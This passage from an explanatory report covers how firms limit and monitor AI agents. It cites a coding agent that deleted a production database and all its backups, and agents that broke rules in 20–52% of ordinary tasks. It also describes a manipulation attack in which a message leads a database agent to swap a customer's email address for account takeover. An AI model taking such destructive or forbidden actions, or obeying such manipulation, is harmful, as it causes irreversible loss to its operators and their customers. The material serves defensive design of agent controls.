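The cap on each refund limits the loss from a single error, and the hourly cap limits the total loss if fraudsters exploit a weakness repeatedly. The 24-hour delay gives staff more chance to catch errors before they cost anything.

The specification also has to state what happens after the agent stops. A refund agent can hand the conversation to a clerk, and the customer loses a few minutes. An agent that stops halfway through reorganising a database could leave it unusable, so the agent needs planned points where it can stop safely.

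Ordinary code outside the model can enforce most of the limits in this table. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), Hong, She and colleagues examined 126 rules for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 74% of them. Nearly all of that 74% needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it.

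The team then ran agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5 with all the rules in their instructions. When nothing else enforced the rules, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20–52% of ordinary tasks. With enforcement, the figure was zero by design, because the code rejected every forbidden action. The in-car assistant completed 72% of its tasks with enforcement and 59% without it. Success also rose in the other tests, though some of those gains were small enough to be chance. One likely reason for the gains is that a blocked agent gets an error message and can try a permitted route.

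Current models probably break fewer rules than GPT-5 did, but the case for enforcement in code doesn't depend on the exact rate. A more important limitation is that code enforces only the rules someone has thought of and written correctly. The team left out ten medical rules because coding them, for example to check dosage units, required an expert. Code also couldn't enforce rules about tone, invented facts, or whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation. Nor can it enforce the retailer's rule about legal threats, so the agent may fail to stop when it should.

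### How firms restrict their agents

Pan and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on what firms do in practice. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each. Fourteen of the teams ran agents in full production and six ran them in pilots. The researchers also received 306 survey responses, 86 of them about deployed systems.

In the survey, 38% ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, far more than ranked compliance or governance first. The interviews suggest that teams manage unreliability mainly by restricting what agents can do and where:

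- One agent investigates software incidents and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the live system.
- Agents that can make changes work in a sandbox, and their output has to pass automatic checks before it reaches production.
- Some teams hide the live system behind a simplified interface that offers only approved operations.
- One team gives its agent the same access rights as the employee using it.

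Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. An agent that handles insurance approvals, for example, always checks coverage, then medical necessity, then risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox. In the survey, 47% of systems took fewer than five steps before a person intervened.

The study shows that restrictions are common among agents that reach users, but it does not show how much the restrictions reduce errors. It has no comparison group of unrestricted agents and does not include teams whose agents failed before deployment. The participants came largely from the researchers' own networks, and every survey question was optional, so the figures on steps come from 60 systems.

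OpenAI's dots, agents it launched in September 2026, have much wider access and keep working when their users are away. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that they run on GPT-6 Astra and that each has its own cloud computer. Their work includes scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

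A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, but it uses read-only tools when it looks in the background for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes a tester whose dot noticed he had forgotten to invoice a client, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can also set custom rules, and a separate check takes place before dots act.

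Letting the agent read freely but restricting what it sends is sensible. However, the user chooses the apps and the rules, and so in effect sets the agent's operational design domain (ODD), perhaps without realising it, as Geoffrey Fowler did when he logged Operator in to his grocery accounts. The separate check would help less if it used a similar model, which could miss the same problems as the agent.

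For the persistent agents it uses in its own work, OpenAI combines sandboxes, automatic review, monitoring and a distinct identity for the agent. An agent with its own identity can have fewer permissions than the employee it works for, rather than inheriting all of them.

### Checks during operation

A fixed specification can't show whether conditions are right at a particular moment. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose checking an agent's plan in three layers. Their example is a care robot that has to visit several residents and bring water if needed.

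| Layer | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether the plan follows the instructions, rules and ethical limits | It rejects a visit during rest hours |
| Operational | Whether current conditions are inside the ODD, and how much freedom the agent may have | It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Whether each action is safe as it happens | It halts the robot when a resident enters the corridor |

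The operational layer sets an "autonomy envelope", which consists of a level of autonomy, a list of permitted tools and a maximum number of steps before a checkpoint. The envelope can shrink during a task. For instance, a database agent could lose permission to make changes whenever the latest backup is more than an hour old.

If the layers do their jobs with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

chance that the whole system is safe ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

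Under this formula, three layers that each work 99% of the time guarantee only 97% reliability overall. Each layer covers a different danger and can't back up the others, so a failure in any of them makes the system unsafe. A 99.9% guarantee would require each layer to work about 99.97% of the time.

Those probabilities have to come from tests, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so formulas for independent trials don't apply directly. A new model or lasting drift in the environment requires new estimates. If one model runs several layers, their failures may coincide, which makes the formula too pessimistic to be of much use. The framework also covers only a single agent and can't guarantee that messages from other agents are reliable.

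The argument for requiring all three layers is that each needs information that becomes available at a different time. This is convincing for a robot, but a refund agent can check its authority, the account and the payment at almost the same time. For simple software tasks, separating the checks therefore matters less than having all of them.

A monitor could also learn the limits from records of past operation. Christensen and colleagues tested their method for deriving operational design domains from data on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, with about 622,000 recorded conditions for one and 386,000 for the other. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the known domain. But at the thresholds they calibrated, it accepted only 59% and 46% of the valid conditions, because the recorded data didn't cover the rest.

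For an agent, such a monitor might stop any session that changed far more records than past sessions had. It would suit quantities such as the number of records or the length of a session, but not the content of an instruction. Christensen and colleagues also warn that their method finds where data are dense and does not determine what is safe. If staff had routinely run an agent without a backup, the monitor would treat that as normal. Christensen and colleagues have not tested how well the method works when conditions in use differ from those in the data.

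### A database agent in four tiers

Suppose a company wants an agent to maintain its customer database. It will tolerate average losses of $100 a day from the agent's errors in each tier, and for now it assumes that nobody catches errors before they do harm. The harm formula, with invented costs, gives the acceptable error rates, and the exact form of the rule of three gives the number of error-free trials needed to show the agent meets them.

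| Tier | Actions a day | Harm of an error | Acceptable error rate | Error-free trials | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | 500 | $10 (an analyst repeats a query) | 2% | 149 | An attempt to read a forbidden table, which suspends all access |
| Changes in a test copy | 200 | $50 (an engineer rebuilds the copy) | 1% | 299 | Any command that reaches outside the copy |
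| Reversible production changes | 100 | $1,000 (customers lose service during a restore) | 0.1% | 2,995 | Three errors within 1,000 changes, or a failed test of the backup |
| Irreversible production changes | 1 | $1 million (the company loses records for good) | 0.01% | 29,956 | Any wrong deletion, or any attempt to delete without authorisation |

**Read-only access.** The $10 figure covers wrong answers but not leaks. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. An agent that can read a customer table and send email could disclose the whole table. The company should restrict the agent's outgoing messages as well as its access to the database.

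**Changes in a test copy.** The company can run these 299 trials in the copy, since errors there do little harm. It should also run the 2,995 trials for the next tier there, which takes 15 days at 200 changes a day. The trials for the next tier count only if the copy resembles the live database in size, contents and traffic.

**Reversible production changes.** A single error shouldn't send the agent back, because even an agent exactly at the 0.1% limit averages one error per 1,000 changes. The threshold is therefore three errors in 1,000 changes. An agent at the limit would reach it in about 8% of such periods, while an agent with five times that error rate would reach it in about 88%. A failed backup test is different, because changes can't be reversed without a backup, however accurate the agent is.

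**Irreversible production changes.** At one deletion a day, 29,956 trials would take 82 years. Rehearsing the deletions in the test copy could shorten this to about five months, but the software would probably change in that time.

The $100 average is also a poor standard for this tier, because an agent that met it would still have a 3.6% chance each year of causing a million-dollar loss. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) set hard limits on the probability of severe harms, which an operator may not exceed in exchange for savings elsewhere. If the company would accept only a 0.1% chance a year, the agent could make at most one error in 365,000 deletions, and showing this would take about 1.1 million trials without an error.

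The company should therefore not rely on the agent's accuracy here. Abbas and colleagues recommend separating the writing of an action from the authority to carry it out, so the agent could prepare a deletion for a person to authorise. Better still, the company could remove most of this tier by hiding deleted records for 30 days before erasing them.

An organization that deploys a software agent needs to keep backups where the agent can't delete them, because otherwise it can't rely on them to reverse the agent's other deletions. In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, Lambert (2026) cites a company founder who said that in April a coding agent deleted his production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider.

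### Changing software and hostile instructions

A supplier can change an interface overnight, and the agent then works outside the conditions in which it passed its tests. The company can detect some changes by automatically comparing the database's structure and the model's version with recorded values, and suspend the agent's write access when either differs. It can also ask the agent a few questions with known answers every morning, which might reveal that a field's meaning has changed even though the database's structure has not.

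The database agent needs 2,995 trials to qualify for reversible production changes and completes only about 1,000 in five working days, so it can never qualify if something important changes every week. Freezing versions helps for a while. Pan and colleagues describe a team that kept old models running beside new ones because upgrades could break its agents.

For the same reason, a certificate becomes less valuable when the agent changes. A certificate under a scheme such as AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, would be most informative to a buyer if it listed the model version, tools and permissions that the assessors tested, and expired when any of these changed significantly.

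Hostile instructions are harder to exclude because an agent that handles email or web pages routinely reads text from strangers. Hong and colleagues ran 50 medical records tasks in which a simulated user tried to make the agent break a rule. GPT-5 broke an enforceable rule in 62% of the tasks with a limited set of tools and in 78% with a broader set. Enforcing the rules in code prevented all of these violations.

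An attacker can still do harm through actions that the agent's permissions allow. If the database agent may update customers' email addresses, an attacker could use a convincing message to get the agent to replace a customer's address with the attacker's own, and then reset the customer's password. The company could limit the damage by capping the number of addresses the agent may change in an hour, and prevent much of it by requiring confirmation from the old address for each change. The cap would also limit the damage from attacks that nobody foresaw, though it wouldn't prevent them.

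### How many errors human review catches

Many firms rely on people to catch errors that get past other limits. Pan and colleagues had answers for 31 systems, 74% of which used human review to evaluate the agent's work. The study doesn't report what share of errors the reviewers caught, so it can't show whether the review was effective.

The 28% catch rate in the mammogram study is a good reason not to assume a high catch rate elsewhere without measuring it. Approving database commands is very different from reading mammograms, though, and a reviewer with a clear list of forbidden commands might do much better.

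The reviewer's catch rate strongly affects how much testing the agent needs. In the tier for reversible production changes, a reviewer who caught 90% of errors would raise the agent's acceptable error rate to 1%, so 299 error-free trials would be enough. If the reviewer caught only 28%, the agent would need about 2,160.

Reviewers are likely to pay less attention as the agent improves. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who checks 100 changes a day will see a bad one about once every ten days. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time, so the approval record doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful or approves by habit.

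The company could measure a reviewer's attention by planting harmless errors among the changes. A reviewer who caught 54 of 60 would have an estimated catch rate of 90%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 80% to 96%. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, which are often harder to spot than ones people invent.

Pan and colleagues describe how some teams reduce the load on human reviewers. A language model scores its confidence in each answer, and the teams send the doubtful answers to experts and have people check a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because no other part of the process can reveal wrong answers that the model scored with high confidence.

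A firm should also decide the reviewer's role. Khlaaf's ODD lists nine possible roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors, providing accountability, adding friction, and being a "warm body". She warns that vague roles hide risks and that developers have used human involvement to shift accountability. A clerk who has ten seconds for each approval and no power to stop the agent is unlikely to prevent an error but can still be blamed for it.

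### The cost of tight limits

Restrictions can make an agent much less useful. Bensalem and colleagues concede that a layer that blocked every action would count as safe under their framework. Hong and colleagues found higher task success with rules that forbid specific wrong actions, but this may not hold for frequent approvals or limits on session length, which they did not test and which also interrupt correct work.

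Suppose a database job takes an agent 500 steps and would take a person two hours. If someone has to approve every ten steps, the job needs 50 approvals. At two minutes each, the approvals take 100 minutes, so the agent saves only 20 minutes of human time. Limits of ten steps were common in 2025, but agents can now complete much longer software tasks, so such limits waste more human time than they did.

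The company could instead let the agent run all 500 steps in a test copy and have a person approve the finished change before it reaches production. If that review took half an hour, the agent would save 90 minutes. This approach works well when automatic tests can show most of what the change did. When they can't, the reviewer has to judge 500 steps at once and may miss an error that would have been obvious in a group of ten.
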